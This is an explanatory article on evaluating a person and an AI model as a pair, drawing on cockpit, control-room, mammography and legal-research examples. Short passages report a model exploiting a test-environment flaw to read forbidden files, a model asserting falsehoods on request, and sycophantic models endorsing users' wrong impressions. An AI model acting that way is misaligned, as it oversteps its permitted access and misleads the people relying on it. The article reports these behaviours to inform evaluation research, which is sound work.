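# Evaluating the alignment of a person and an AI model working together

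## What it means to evaluate a person and a model together

AI alignment is research that tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Most of its tests are standalone evaluations, which examine a model by itself. An evaluator gives the model one or more prompts and directly scores its responses for correctness, honesty or willingness to assist with harm. Pair evaluation instead scores the conclusion that a person reaches with the model's help. A pair means one person and one AI model working on the same task, treated as a single system with one final conclusion. The idea dates back to at least 1985, when David Woods was writing about "joint cognitive systems", but it has only recently entered the debate about how to test language models.

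### How developers test alignment now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes current practice in detail. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. To assess alignment, Anthropic combined fixed behavioural tests, automated conversations, probes of the model's internal activity, a review of training data, monitoring of use by its own staff, and reports from outside testers. The testing centred on the model itself rather than on products such as the Claude app.

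Much of the evaluation relies on automated conversations. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of the method, describes 2,300 sessions drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. In each session, an investigator model plays the user and invents the results of any tools, and a separate judge model scores the behaviour of the model being tested on roughly 30 dimensions. Anthropic's definition of misaligned behaviour includes deception and cooperation with a user's misuse.

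When the person in a session is simulated, no one ends up with a real belief that can be checked for accuracy. Anthropic ran into this limit when it tested how well Mythos 5.1 could run influence campaigns. A version of the model without safeguards scored in a range the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the test appeared saturated and partly because the targets were simulated.

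### A definition for the pair

A person and a model working together can be defined as aligned on a task to the extent that the conclusions the person ends up holding or acting on are accurate and serve that person's goal. Accuracy alone is not enough. For example, a patient who wants to know whether to go to hospital tonight may come away with a correct understanding of the causes of headache but still not know whether to go.

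Ground truth is the answer that evaluators accept as correct and score against. Augmentation means that the pair does better than the person alone. Synergy, which many papers call complementarity, means that the pair does better than either the person or the model alone. According to meta-analyses, synergy is much harder to obtain than augmentation. Over-reliance occurs when the person adopts a wrong answer from the model, and under-reliance occurs when the person rejects a right one.

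### How the more accurate model can make the worse pair

Take a doctor who reads scans with the help of one of two models. Model A is right 95% of the time and never signals doubt. The doctor cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones, follows it throughout, and is therefore right 95% of the time. Model B is right only 88% of the time, but it flags all of its errors and nothing else. The doctor accepts the unflagged answers, works through the flagged 12% unaided, and gets 80% of those right. The pair reaches

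0.88 + 0.12 × 0.80 = 0.976,

or 97.6%. A standalone evaluation puts Model A seven points ahead, while a pair evaluation puts Model B ahead by 2.6 points.

The example is idealised, but its conclusion holds under some departures from the ideal. Model B still makes the better pair if the doctor gets only a little over 58% of the flagged cases right. It can also raise some false alarms. If the doctor stays at 80% on flagged cases, Model B remains the better choice until the flags cover a quarter of all cases, which is about one needless flag for every useful one. Missed errors do more damage, and Model A makes the better pair once Model B flags fewer than about 73% of its mistakes. If the doctor ignores the flags, the pair with Model B gets 88% of cases right.

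Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out a general version. Their imagined user either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the task personally, at a cost λ in time and effort. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. If the user is right with probability *a* when solving the task, a rational user accepts the recommendation whenever the model's stated confidence is at least

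*a* − λ / (1 + β).

With a user who never errs (*a* = 1), a cost of 0.5 and a penalty of 1, the confidence threshold is 75%. The user ignores the model when its confidence is below that, so its accuracy on those cases doesn't help the pair. A developer can therefore raise the pair's payoff by giving up accuracy on doubtful cases to make the model confidently right on more of the others. On an artificial dataset built to resemble the paper's illustration of this effect, training a linear model for the pair's payoff raised that payoff from 0.593 to 0.654 and lowered the model's own accuracy from about 86% to 69%.

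On four real datasets, however, covering lending, credit risk, reoffending and hospital deaths, the same training mostly raised the payoff expected from the model's stated confidence, but the actual payoff fell on all four. The experiments also used a formula in place of human users, which assumed that a user is rational and takes the model's confidence at face value. Bansal and colleagues therefore showed that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does so among working doctors or programmers.

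The gap between two models' scores can change when real users work with them. In *ChatBench* (2025), a dataset of people answering benchmark questions with an AI model's help, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b scored 25 percentage points apart on free-text answers when tested alone, but only 5 points apart in one of the conditions with users. Both models are now old, and their ranking did not reverse, but the smaller gap would matter to a hospital deciding whether to pay more for the higher-scoring model.

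### Proposals for testing pairs

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make the fullest recent case for routinely testing people and models together in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. They argue that benchmarks steer research, so benchmarks that pit a model against a person steer it towards replacing people, which can displace workers and depress wages. Such benchmarks also fail to reward asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty and adjusting to what the other party already knows. They add that safety researchers in effect already test a person with a model when they evaluate whether the model could help someone design a bioweapon, and that testing the model alone would greatly underestimate the danger.

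They propose three groups of measures.

| Group | What evaluators would measure |
|---|---|
| Team task performance | Quality of the outcome, efficiency, robustness, innovation |
| Outcomes for the person | Satisfaction, skills gained, mental load, appropriate trust, sense of control |
| Fluency of collaboration | Communication overhead, shared understanding, adaptability, recovery from mistakes |

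The quality of the outcome and appropriate trust are the most direct measures of whether a pair is aligned. The other measures help to explain a result or show how much time and effort it took. For example, a conversation can be pleasant and efficient but still leave the person with the wrong diagnosis.

Testing a person and a model together can be expensive, so Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of tests. The first uses standalone benchmarks to screen for basic capability quickly and cheaply. The second uses stand-ins for people, such as simulated users (language models instructed to play the human participant), to work on the design of the collaboration quickly and at moderate cost. The third uses real participants, which is slow and expensive, and is reserved for systems close to deployment or for setting a baseline in a new field. The second tier is the least reliable. Kulveit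 and colleagues acknowledge that current simulated users probably underrepresent bias, fatigue, emotion and the variety of real people, and the best correlation achieved by the simulators in *ChatBench* was 0.63.

They also concede that standalone evaluation answers "a different question" and should continue. A self-driving car needs testing on its own, even though it will share the road with human drivers and work under human fleet operators. They object that the field often treats the standalone question as the only one worth asking.

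As a first benchmark, they suggest using real software issues from public code repositories to compare a person alone, a model alone, the two working together in real time, and the two taking turns. Evaluators would record how many issues each arrangement resolved, how long it took, and how often participants were right to accept or override a suggestion. They would also test the participants without help before and after. Participants' skill at working with AI is a confounder that needs attention from the start.

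Kulveit and colleagues make an argument and propose a design, but their evidence is thinner in places than their prose suggests. They cite Bansal and colleagues as showing that maximising a model's accuracy can hurt the team because people struggle to predict complex models. In that work, higher accuracy hurt the team because of an assumed rule for accepting advice, and the work did not show people struggling to predict complex models.

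A proposal from Stanford reaches a similar place by way of economics. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, call for "centaur evaluations", named after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, in which people and AI systems solve tasks jointly. The project page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, requires each such evaluation to specify the human (who takes part and with what training), the interface (what each side can see and do) and the scoring rule. It then treats performance as the output of a production function,

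*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*),

where *K* is the budget of computation or text tokens and *L* is minutes of human time. Setting *L* to zero gives the model alone, and setting *K* to zero gives the person alone.

The notation is useful because it makes human time part of the result. In the doctor example, Model A does better when *L* is zero, and Model B does better once the doctor has enough minutes to work through the flagged scans. A ranking of models is therefore incomplete unless it states the value of *L*. The notation also lets a hospital manager ask how much an additional minute of the doctor's attention would improve the result. So far, this kind of evaluation is mostly a proposal. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its own centaur evaluations as still in preparation, and lists expense, poor reproducibility and the lack of trusted human simulators among the reasons such tests are rare.

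### Alignment or usefulness

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object to the word "alignment". In most safety research, it refers to what a model is disposed to do, especially when nobody is checking. A doctor could get excellent advice for years from a model with hidden aims, and a pair could score poorly only because an exhausted doctor misread an honest model. Stronger models also know more, so pair scores may rise with capability even if the models become no more honest. On this view, pair evaluation measures usefulness, and calling it alignment confuses two things that safety researchers have good reason to keep separate.

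A model's output can look fine and still lead the person reading it to form a false belief. Suppose a model writes that a drug is safe at the usual dose, but doesn't mention the exception for kidney disease until the ninth paragraph. If a doctor whose patient has kidney disease stops reading at the third paragraph, the doctor and the model have together made a dangerous mistake, even though every sentence the model wrote was true.

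Flattery is a harder case for standalone tests. A model might answer 95% of neutrally worded questions correctly but tend to agree with any opinion the user expresses. It would pass a neutral test, which contains no opinions to agree with. But if doctors arrive with a wrong first impression in 20% of cases, the model endorses half of those impressions, and the doctors take the endorsement as confirmation, at least 10% of cases would end in error. Evaluators can and do write pressure into standalone tests. Anthropic, for example, found Mythos 5.1 more willing than its recent predecessors to assert known falsehoods when a system prompt asked for them and the model judged the harm to be low. However, a scripted test cannot measure how often real doctors bring a wrong impression, or how many would have dropped it had the model disagreed.

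The reply holds for failures of that sort, where the harm lies in what a person comes to believe or do, but it doesn't address hidden aims. A model could give any number of accurate diagnoses and still have such aims, so looking for them still requires standalone tests and the study of model internals. Also, if the definition counts only accuracy and the person's own goal, a poisoner who gets correct instructions from a model belongs to a well-aligned pair. Anthropic counts giving those instructions as misalignment because it considers people outside the conversation. Pair alignment is therefore only one component of alignment, and a pair can score high on it even when the person's goal is harmful.

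Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, go much further and call the regulation of the human-AI unit "the proper locus of alignment". They argue that AI systems increasingly determine what information people see, how their options are presented and when decisions come up, so misalignment is a property of the whole system and tighter external control of the model will not fix it. One objection is that a statistical program has no intentions to coordinate with. They reply that their claim is about the effects of the interaction, not the nature of the machine. They also reject the view that good supervision is enough, because a model working through many steps can act faster than its supervisor can follow and can change the habits of thought that supervision depends on.

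Much of this is plausible as a description of daily use, but the exclusive claim is harder to accept. In the same system card, Anthropic reports that during an outside evaluation, Fable 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files it should not have been able to reach. The failure was the model's, and no person's beliefs had become distorted. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework and that turning its concepts into measurable variables is still an open problem. They suggest tracking whether a person's decisions follow the model's more closely with repeated use. That would detect dependence, but the person and the model could agree closely and both be wrong.

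### What a pair's record proves

Suppose a clinic has evaluated a person and a model as a pair, and the pair did well. A patient now has to decide whether to believe today's diagnosis before the correct answer is known. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. The paper treats the person and the model working under a fixed protocol as the process. On this view, the patient has good reason to accept the diagnosis if that process is reliable for that task.

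Past synergy counts as evidence of reliability, but on their account it is neither necessary nor sufficient. If a model makes no errors, no pair can beat it, yet a doctor who simply defers to it is still part of a reliable process. Conversely, a person who is right 40% of the time and a model that is right 45% of the time achieve synergy if they reach 50% together, but a pair that is wrong half the time is not reliable. An average can also conceal a group of patients for whom the pair does worse than the doctor alone.

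The model's reliability does not determine the reliability of the pair. Ferrario and colleagues describe a mathematics student, Jack, who uses a free chatbot that makes plausible mistakes. Jack catches many of them by demanding alternative calculations, trying edge cases and checking the results against a textbook. A classmate therefore has some reason to copy Jack's homework, but very little reason to copy the chatbot's. A pair made up of an untrained user and an excellent model may be fragile, even if it sometimes gets good results.

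A record of accuracy needs support from other facts: whether the task measures the right thing, whether the users have been trained, and whether anyone monitors the errors. The record must also come from the same pair of person and model. Ferrario and colleagues treat instability under updates as a weakness in the evidence, because a clinic that installs a new version of its model has replaced half of the process that produced the record.

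## Mapping how a conclusion is produced: cockpits, control rooms and clinics

Before a hospital or law firm can evaluate a pair, it has to know how the pair arrives at an answer. The evaluator follows each piece of information from where it enters, through every person and tool that handles it, to the conclusion somebody acts on. This method comes from work on distributed cognition, the view that people and their tools can remember, calculate and judge together, and that researchers can study those processes in the group as a whole. A classic example concerns two pilots, their instruments and the few speeds they need to land.

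### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins (1995) describes the descent of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a mid-sized airliner. Its wings give plenty of lift at high speed but too little at landing speed, so the crew extends slats and flaps, surfaces on the front and rear edges of the wing that increase lift. Each slat and flap setting has a minimum safe speed, below which the aircraft comes closer to a stall, a sudden loss of lift that makes it lose height. The crew cannot extend everything early, because high speeds put heavy loads on the flaps. They have to change each setting close to the right speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight.

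One pilot flies the aircraft while the other handles the radio, the aircraft's systems and the checklists. They prepare the speeds about 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when the workload is light, and use them during the descent.

1. The second pilot reads the aircraft's weight from a display on the fuel gauge. In Hutchins's illustration it is 121,600 lb.
2. The second pilot opens a booklet of printed cards, usually one for every 2,000 lb, at the card for 122,000 lb, and posts it where both pilots can see it, a few inches below the weight display.
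3. The second pilot reads the speeds aloud, and the flying pilot repeats them.
4. Each pilot slides four markers, called speed bugs, around the edge of an airspeed dial. They go at 227 knots (the minimum with slats and flaps retracted), 177 knots (slats extended), 152 knots (flaps at 15 degrees) and 128 knots (the landing speed with flaps at 40 degrees).
5. As the aircraft slows and the needle nears a bug, the flying pilot calls for the next setting. The second pilot checks that the speed suits it and moves the lever.
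6. On the final approach, each pilot compares the bugs on one dial with those on the other dial and with the card, and confirms aloud that they are correct.

The same speeds appear first in print, then in speech, and then as positions on a dial. Once the bugs are in place, the pilots only need to see whether the needle is getting close to the bug, without recalling or even reading the number 177. Another, orange bug marks the target speed, and because its base is about ten knots wide, a pilot can see at a glance whether the aircraft is within five knots of the target. An engineer who worked on a similar Boeing instrument told Hutchins that the base is that wide so that it never hides more than one large tick on the scale. Pilots discovered the five-knot check themselves, so an evaluator who worked only from the design documents would miss it.

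Changing how information is displayed can also remove a check. In a later paper, *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow*, Hutchins discusses the airspeed tapes that were replacing round dials. A tape shows the current speed accurately, but pilots have to look straight at it, and they cannot easily see where that speed falls within the aircraft's operating range. He mentions at least one fatal accident connected with pilots losing track of their speed while using a tape.

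### Which errors the crew can catch

An evaluator can use the account of the MD-80 to work out where the crew has a chance to notice a mistake.

| Error | What can expose it | How it gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The second pilot opens the wrong card | Comparing the weight on the card with the weight display | The pilots compare only speeds, which all come from the wrong card |
| The second pilot misreads a speed and says it aloud | Looking at the card again | The flying pilot faithfully repeats the wrong number, and nobody returns to the card |
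| The flying pilot mishears a speed | The second pilot listening to the repetition | The second pilot is busy, and the later comparison of dials is careless |
| One pilot puts a bug in the wrong place | Comparing the two dials | Both pilots confirm out of habit without looking |
| The flying pilot calls for a setting at the wrong speed | The second pilot checking the speed first | The second pilot moves the lever automatically |
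| The weight display is wrong | A pilot's sense of what the aircraft should weigh | The pilots have no second measurement to compare it with |

Hutchins thinks swapping two digits is probably the most common error in reading the card. The dial gives some protection, because a pilot who read 152 as 125 would put the 15-degree flap bug below the landing speed of 128, where it would look out of place.

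A wrong weight is more dangerous. Suppose the display is 10,000 lb too low. The second pilot picks a card with speeds that are too slow, both pilots set those speeds, and the flying pilot repeats them correctly. The two dials match each other and the card, and the card matches the weight display. The crew can complete every comparison and still fly too close to a stall, because all the values they compare come from the same wrong weight. An evaluator therefore needs to find out whether the compared values come from separate sources, as well as how many comparisons there are.

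The same caution applies to a procedure that Hutchins praises in the later paper. In the late 1980s an airline told its pilots that whoever set a new target altitude should announce it and point at the display until the other pilot read it aloud. By Hutchins's count, this raised the number of chances to detect an error from four to eight. But if air traffic control had given the crew the wrong altitude, the values could match in all eight comparisons.

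### Why testing the pilots is not enough

Hutchins argues that nobody could work out these properties by studying the pilots one at a time. A pilot who had forgotten all four speeds could still use the bugs, and a pilot with a perfect memory could still have the wrong speeds after reading the wrong card. In his view, the bugs let pilots judge whether two things on a dial are close together instead of recalling and comparing numbers, but they don't improve the pilots' memory. A full theory of human memory would explain why a cockpit needs so many aids outside the pilots' heads, but not how the cockpit keeps track of its speeds.

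The practical claim is that the result depends on how people and tools are arranged, and that much of this arrangement can be observed. Anyone in the cockpit can see which card is showing and hear what the pilots say to each other, even though they can't see what a pilot is thinking. An evaluator doesn't have to settle whether a cockpit can literally "remember", which is a question about what the word means.

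Hutchins calls his description a "somewhat stylized account", and critics can fairly object that it shows how the work should go. He took the procedure from an airline's operations manual and drew on his own experience as a pilot and on more than 100 flights as an observer. He never saw a crew fail to compute and set the approach speeds, but he doesn't report how often crews made smaller errors or which checks caught them. He says that how much crews check probably depends on how much time they have and whether they feel things are going well.

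Written procedures can also leave out work that people do successfully. In a 1994 study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, researchers videotaped control-room crews from two nuclear plants in simulated emergencies and analysed 38 cases. In some, operators used their own assessment of the situation to handle things the procedures did not fully cover. An evaluator can draft the map from the manual, but has to correct it by watching people work.

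### What an observer finds in a control room

Some of the most useful checks are too informal to appear in any manual. *Collaboration and control* (Heath and Luff, 1992) aims to describe the unspoken practices through which staff in London Underground control rooms keep each other informed. The research included audio and video recordings, observation and interviews, according to AcaWiki's summary of their 1991 paper on the Bakerloo line, *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*.

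A controller manages the gaps between trains and speaks to drivers, while an information assistant makes announcements to passengers. Both can see a strip of lights that shows where the trains are. Martin explains in *Control Rooms* (2011) that the assistant listens to the controller's calls and prepares announcements from them without having to ask. The controller makes this easier by wording the calls so that the assistant can follow, or by looking pointedly at the lights. According to AcaWiki, the controller also mutters the numbers aloud when he or she has to rework the timetable.

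They also use these habits to catch oversights. In one episode, a controller was on the phone and paying no attention to a crisis on the line. The assistant glanced quickly back and forth between the lights and a monitor to attract the controller's attention without openly correcting a colleague. A chart of official duties would not show this check, because watching the trains was the controller's job. We cannot tell from the study how often the staff caught or missed mistakes this way, but it gives evaluators an example of the informal checks to look for.

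It also shows how easily new equipment could remove the check. Heath and Luff warned that giving each person a separate display would make it harder for colleagues to notice where the other was looking. In his later paper, Hutchins cites observations that airline captains found it hard to supervise first officers because they could not easily see the first officer's computer screen. Someone who consults a language model in a private window creates the same problem, because a colleague at the next desk may learn nothing about the question or the answer until the work is finished.

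### The person as a filter for the machine

Unlike a printed speed card, a language model can generate arguments against a user's doubts and change its answer when the question is reworded, so the cockpit is an incomplete guide. The general approach still applies, since pilots and controllers also argue and change their minds. But part of the cockpit's reliability comes from cards that stay the same for the aircraft's whole working life, and a model provides nothing as stable.

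Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, considers a machine closer to a language model, a hypothetical expert program that asks for data and recommends a solution. In 1983, he and Erik Hollnagel described the joint cognitive system, in which people and machines pursue a goal together and designers treat them as one unit. Woods asks what kind of joint system a developer creates by trying only to build a program that is usually right.

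The user starts the session, the program decides what data it wants, the user supplies the data, and the program returns an answer. The user may ask for a justification and then accepts or overrides the answer. Tracing the information through these steps shows that the person's only jobs are to gather data for the program and filter out its bad answers. In an example Woods found in the medical literature of the time, a program's designers suggested letting doctors enter facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of them, to make the doctors more willing to accept its advice. An evaluator's map would show no path from those facts to the program's answer.

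The filtering job has a further problem, which Woods calls a responsibility/authority double-bind. The user remains responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine, but may face serious consequences for overriding it wrongly. Woods thought users might respond by always rejecting the machine's answers, or by always accepting them and giving up their own judgement. By contrast, when a doctor refers a patient to a human specialist, the specialist generally takes on both the authority and the responsibility. An evaluator who writes "the doctor can override" on a map should therefore also find out what has happened to doctors who did.

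A user also needs skill to recognise a bad answer, and people acquire that skill by doing the work the machine has taken over. Woods raised this as a question, and researchers have since begun to test it. He quotes a description of a circuit-design program that does nearly the whole job but leaves five wires unconnected. To finish the design, the engineer has to think through the entire problem again, because they don't know why the program put anything where it did.

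A person can filter a machine's answers by solving the problem independently and comparing results. Woods calls this a redundant design, because the person and the machine do the same job. In a diverse design they do different jobs. For example, a doctor might propose a treatment and the machine might look for side effects or conditions the doctor has overlooked. Woods leaves open which design is more reliable, although he thinks developers overuse redundancy. The answer largely depends on whether the doctor and the machine make mistakes on the same cases. If both work from the same misleading referral letter, their agreement is little evidence that they are right.

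Woods also draws on studies of university computer users who went to human advisers for help. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser asked for particular facts, thought about them and announced a solution, often to a slightly different problem from the one the user had. In the better meetings, the two people worked out together what the problem was. A map should therefore begin with the need that led the person to ask the machine their first question.

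Woods judges success by the joint performance of the person and the machine, which he says should exceed what either could achieve alone. Ferrario and colleagues do not require this synergy of a reliable pair. Woods was arguing from an imaginary system, and he left readers to judge how closely real ones resembled it. Someone using a language model can ask follow-up questions and steer the conversation, so his complaint that the machine controls the exchange is weaker now, though the person still has to filter the answers.

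### When a computer aid misses a cancer

Woods wrote that very little was known about what makes people good or bad at filtering a machine's answers. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) provides some evidence from British breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks a mammogram where it finds a possible abnormality, and a human reader then decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The readers were told to study the films as usual before looking at the marks.

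In an earlier trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, the aid's marks made no significant difference to average performance. But the aid missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show what readers do when it fails. Alberdi and colleagues therefore assembled 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer, and included many cancers that the aid had missed. It had marked the wrong place in 11 of the cancer cases and left 9 unmarked.

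Twenty readers examined the cases with the aid and recalled only 52% of the cancers. The researchers could not tell whether the aid had misled the readers or the cases were difficult, so they asked 19 other readers to examine the same films without the aid.

| What the aid did | Recalled by readers with the aid | Recalled by readers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer (10 cases) | 81% | 90% |
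| Marked only other places (11 cases) | 53% | 66% |
| Made no marks (9 cases) | 21% | 46% |
| All 30 cancers | 52% | 68% |

Some of the cancers may have been impossible to see. The researchers consulted six experienced readers and set aside six such cases, but the difference remained. Of the other cancers, 61% were recalled with the aid and 73% without it. Of the cancers with no marks, 33% were recalled with the aid and 54% without it.

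Readers probably took information from the absence of marks, which the designers had not planned. Versions of the aid placed about two marks on an average case, so readers had reason to treat a film with no marks as probably normal. They may have searched it less carefully, or noticed something suspicious and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. This habit also has benefits. Among healthy cases with no marks, readers with the aid were right 94% of the time, compared with 88% for readers without it. Alberdi and colleagues accept that relying on the absence of marks might be rational. A map that included only the marks would leave out this part of the process.

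The comparison is limited because the researchers designed the second study after seeing the results of the first, so they could not assign readers to the two groups at random. The group with the aid contained more radiologists (12 of 20, compared with 6 of 19), so a lack of qualifications probably does not explain its lower score. However, it also did nine points worse on cancers that the aid had marked correctly. That gap was not statistically significant, but it may reflect a general difference between the groups. Subtracting those nine points from the other gaps, as a rough correction, leaves 16 of the 25 points for cancers with no marks, but only 4 of the 13 for cancers with marks in the wrong place.

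The cases were also unusual, in that half the women had cancer and the aid missed two-thirds of the cancers. The readers had learned in the earlier trial to expect a much more sensitive tool. The study is therefore better evidence that missing marks can mislead readers than of how many cancers clinics miss for that reason.

The readers' own impressions would have given little warning. Only ten of the 20 who used the aid completed a questionnaire afterwards. Of those ten, four thought the aid had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, and five found its marks more useful than before.

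### Mapping a lawyer's research

An evaluator can ask four questions at each step: who holds which information, where it changes form, who can check it, and what happens if the step goes wrong. Suppose a client missed the deadline for an appeal and says the court sent its decision to an old address. The lawyer wants to know whether the court might extend the deadline and asks a language model that can search earlier cases.

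The evaluator first decides what to include in the system, which here is the lawyer, the model and a legal database. The client and the supervising partner are outside the pair, but they belong on the map because they may know something the pair doesn't. The evaluator then watches several sessions, saves the prompts, answers and drafts, notes which court judgments the lawyer opens, and asks the lawyer afterwards what each answer meant.

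| Change of form | Who holds the information | Who can check it | What happens if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client's story becomes notes | The client knows that a neighbour delivered the letter before the deadline, but the notes mention only the wrong address | The client, if the lawyer goes through the notes with them | The lawyer researches the wrong situation |
| The notes become a prompt | The model has only what the lawyer gives it | The lawyer, by comparing the prompt with the notes | The model applies the right law to incomplete facts |
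| The prompt becomes an answer that cites cases | The database has the full judgments | The lawyer, by opening them and checking that they are still good law | The lawyer relies on a case that is invented, misdescribed or out of date |
| The answer becomes the lawyer's opinion | Only the lawyer knows what they took from the answer | A colleague who asks about exceptions | The lawyer overlooks a condition stated in the answer |
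| The opinion becomes written advice | The partner sees the advice but not the conversation | The partner, if the lawyer attaches the prompts and sources | The client never hears about the doubts |

The neighbour plays the same part here as the faulty weight display in the cockpit. The advice would be wrong even if every case the model cites were real, current and accurately described, the lawyer read them all, and a second model given the same prompt agreed. All these checks start from notes that leave out the neighbour. Phoning the client once would help more than spending another hour checking citations.

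The evaluator should also ask what the lawyer concludes when the model doesn't raise a problem. If the model often warns about weak arguments, the lawyer may assume that an argument without a warning is strong, just as the mammogram readers seem to have been reassured by films without marks.

The model's answer needs more testing than a speed card does. A lawyer who asks for cases in which courts extended the deadline may get a more hopeful answer than one who asks how courts usually decide. The evaluator should try several wordings, run each more than once, and see what happens when the lawyer challenges the answer. The model might defend a mistake persuasively or abandon a correct answer under pressure. Asking the model whether it is sure is a weak check unless it leads the lawyer or the model to go back to the court judgments. The evaluator has to repeat these tests after each update to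 the model.

All this takes time, and a law firm handles far more kinds of question than a cockpit crew does on one approach. Hutchins had been doing research on aviation safety for six years when he wrote his account of a single task. *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, a review by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, combined statistical analysis, experiments and observation of people at work. Few organisations could do that much work for every use of a language model. Saved conversations make some of it quicker, but they don't record what the lawyer skimmed, misunderstood or heard from a colleague.

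A firm can limit the cost by mapping only the tasks where a wrong conclusion would do the most harm, and by stopping when new sessions no longer reveal new steps. It can then focus on mistakes that nobody later in the process is likely to catch. For the late appeal, the evaluator could set up a practice case, leave the neighbour out of the notes, and see whether the lawyer phones the client before sending the advice.

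## Comparing the pair with the person alone and the model alone

A map of a lawyer's research shows where mistakes could get through, but not how often they do or whether the lawyer would have done better without the model. To find out, an evaluator can run an experiment with three arms: people working alone, the model working alone, and people working with the model. All three arms get the same cases, and the evaluator scores their answers by the same rule.

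*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment that used this design on several tasks, with the same interface, participant pool and model accuracy in each.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Pair | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

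If *H*, *M* and *P* are the average scores of the person alone, the model alone and the pair, the last two columns are

augmentation = *P* − *H*

synergy = *P* − max(*H*, *M*).

On the hotel reviews, the model alone did better than the pair. Without the model-alone arm, the hotel reviews would look like the greater success, because the model improved people's accuracy by 14 points there and by only 9 on the birds.

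The model-alone arm is cheap to run, but the evaluator has to decide what information the model receives. If the lawyers in the other two arms have to interview a client while the model gets a summary of the facts, the model's score benefits from work that a person did. The evaluator also has to keep the arms separate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two threats that older guidance on trials largely overlooks: people in the person-alone arm may secretly use a model, and the developer may update the model during the trial. The remedies are to monitor what participants do and to use the same version of the model throughout.

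### Putting different tasks on one scale

Researchers who want to combine many experiments can't average a six-point gain in accuracy with a ten-minute saving in time. They first divide each difference by the spread of scores among participants. The usual measure is Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (*A* − *B*) / *s*

Here *A* is the pair's average and *B* is the average it is compared with. The spread *s* is the pooled standard deviation,

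*s* = √{[(*n*₁ − 1)*s*₁² + (*n*₂ − 1)*s*₂²] / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ − 2)},

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of participants in the two arms and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are their standard deviations. *J* is a correction for small samples, roughly 1 − 3 / [4(*n*₁ + *n*₂) − 9].

Suppose 20 lawyers using a model answer 80% of questions correctly on average, 20 others working alone answer 74%, and the standard deviation is 12 points in both groups. The difference is half a standard deviation and *J* is 0.98, so *g* is 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.49 means the average lawyer with the model does better than about 69% of lawyers without it.

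Converting *g* back into percentage points requires the standard deviation. If the lawyers' scores varied less, with a standard deviation of 6 points, the same six-point gain would give a *g* of 0.98.

### The same people or different people

An evaluator can compare people working alone with a different group working with the model, or have everyone work both ways. Two groups may differ in skill, as they may have in the mammography comparison by Alberdi and colleagues. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the groups, but the groups have to be large to keep those differences small.

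Having everyone work both with and without the model removes differences in skill between the groups and needs fewer participants, but people may improve with practice, get tired or remember a case. In the 2024 data, experiments that used the same people in both arms found a larger benefit over the person alone (*g* = 0.74) than experiments that used different people (0.52). Practice is one possible reason, since people may do better the second time with or without a model.

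One compromise is to split the cases into two equal sets. Half the participants use the model on the first set and work alone on the second, and the other half do the reverse. People then work on every case both with and without the model, but nobody sees a case twice.

### When the advice appears

Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, distinguish four arrangements. The person may see the model's answer with the problem, only after giving their own answer, only on request, or after a delay.

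An evaluator who asks for the person's own answer first gets both an unaided answer and an answer with the model's help from each case. Asking first may also change the result. Some studies that Steyvers and Kumar review found that people decide more accurately this way, perhaps because they think for themselves first, while others found no difference. If lawyers normally open the model before reading the file, an experiment that makes them answer first tests a different way of working. People who know that help is coming may also put less effort into their first answer. The evaluator can check for this by including some cases where no help follows.

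How people use a model's suggestions can depend heavily on whether they see them from the start or after doing the task themselves. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep specialists marked arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings. When they saw the model's suggestions after making their own marks, they added many of the suggested events but rarely deleted any of their own. When a version of the model that gave no explanations was available from the start, one participant checked only the moments it had highlighted and skipped the rest of the recording.

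### Experts or crowdworkers

Crowdworkers, people paid to do short tasks online, are cheap and easy to recruit in large numbers, but their tasks are usually simple and have little at stake. Steyvers and Kumar therefore doubt that the results carry over to decisions such as medical diagnosis. They also warn about experiments that replace the model with invented advice at a preset level of accuracy. Such advice may not include the mistakes that a real model tends to share with people.

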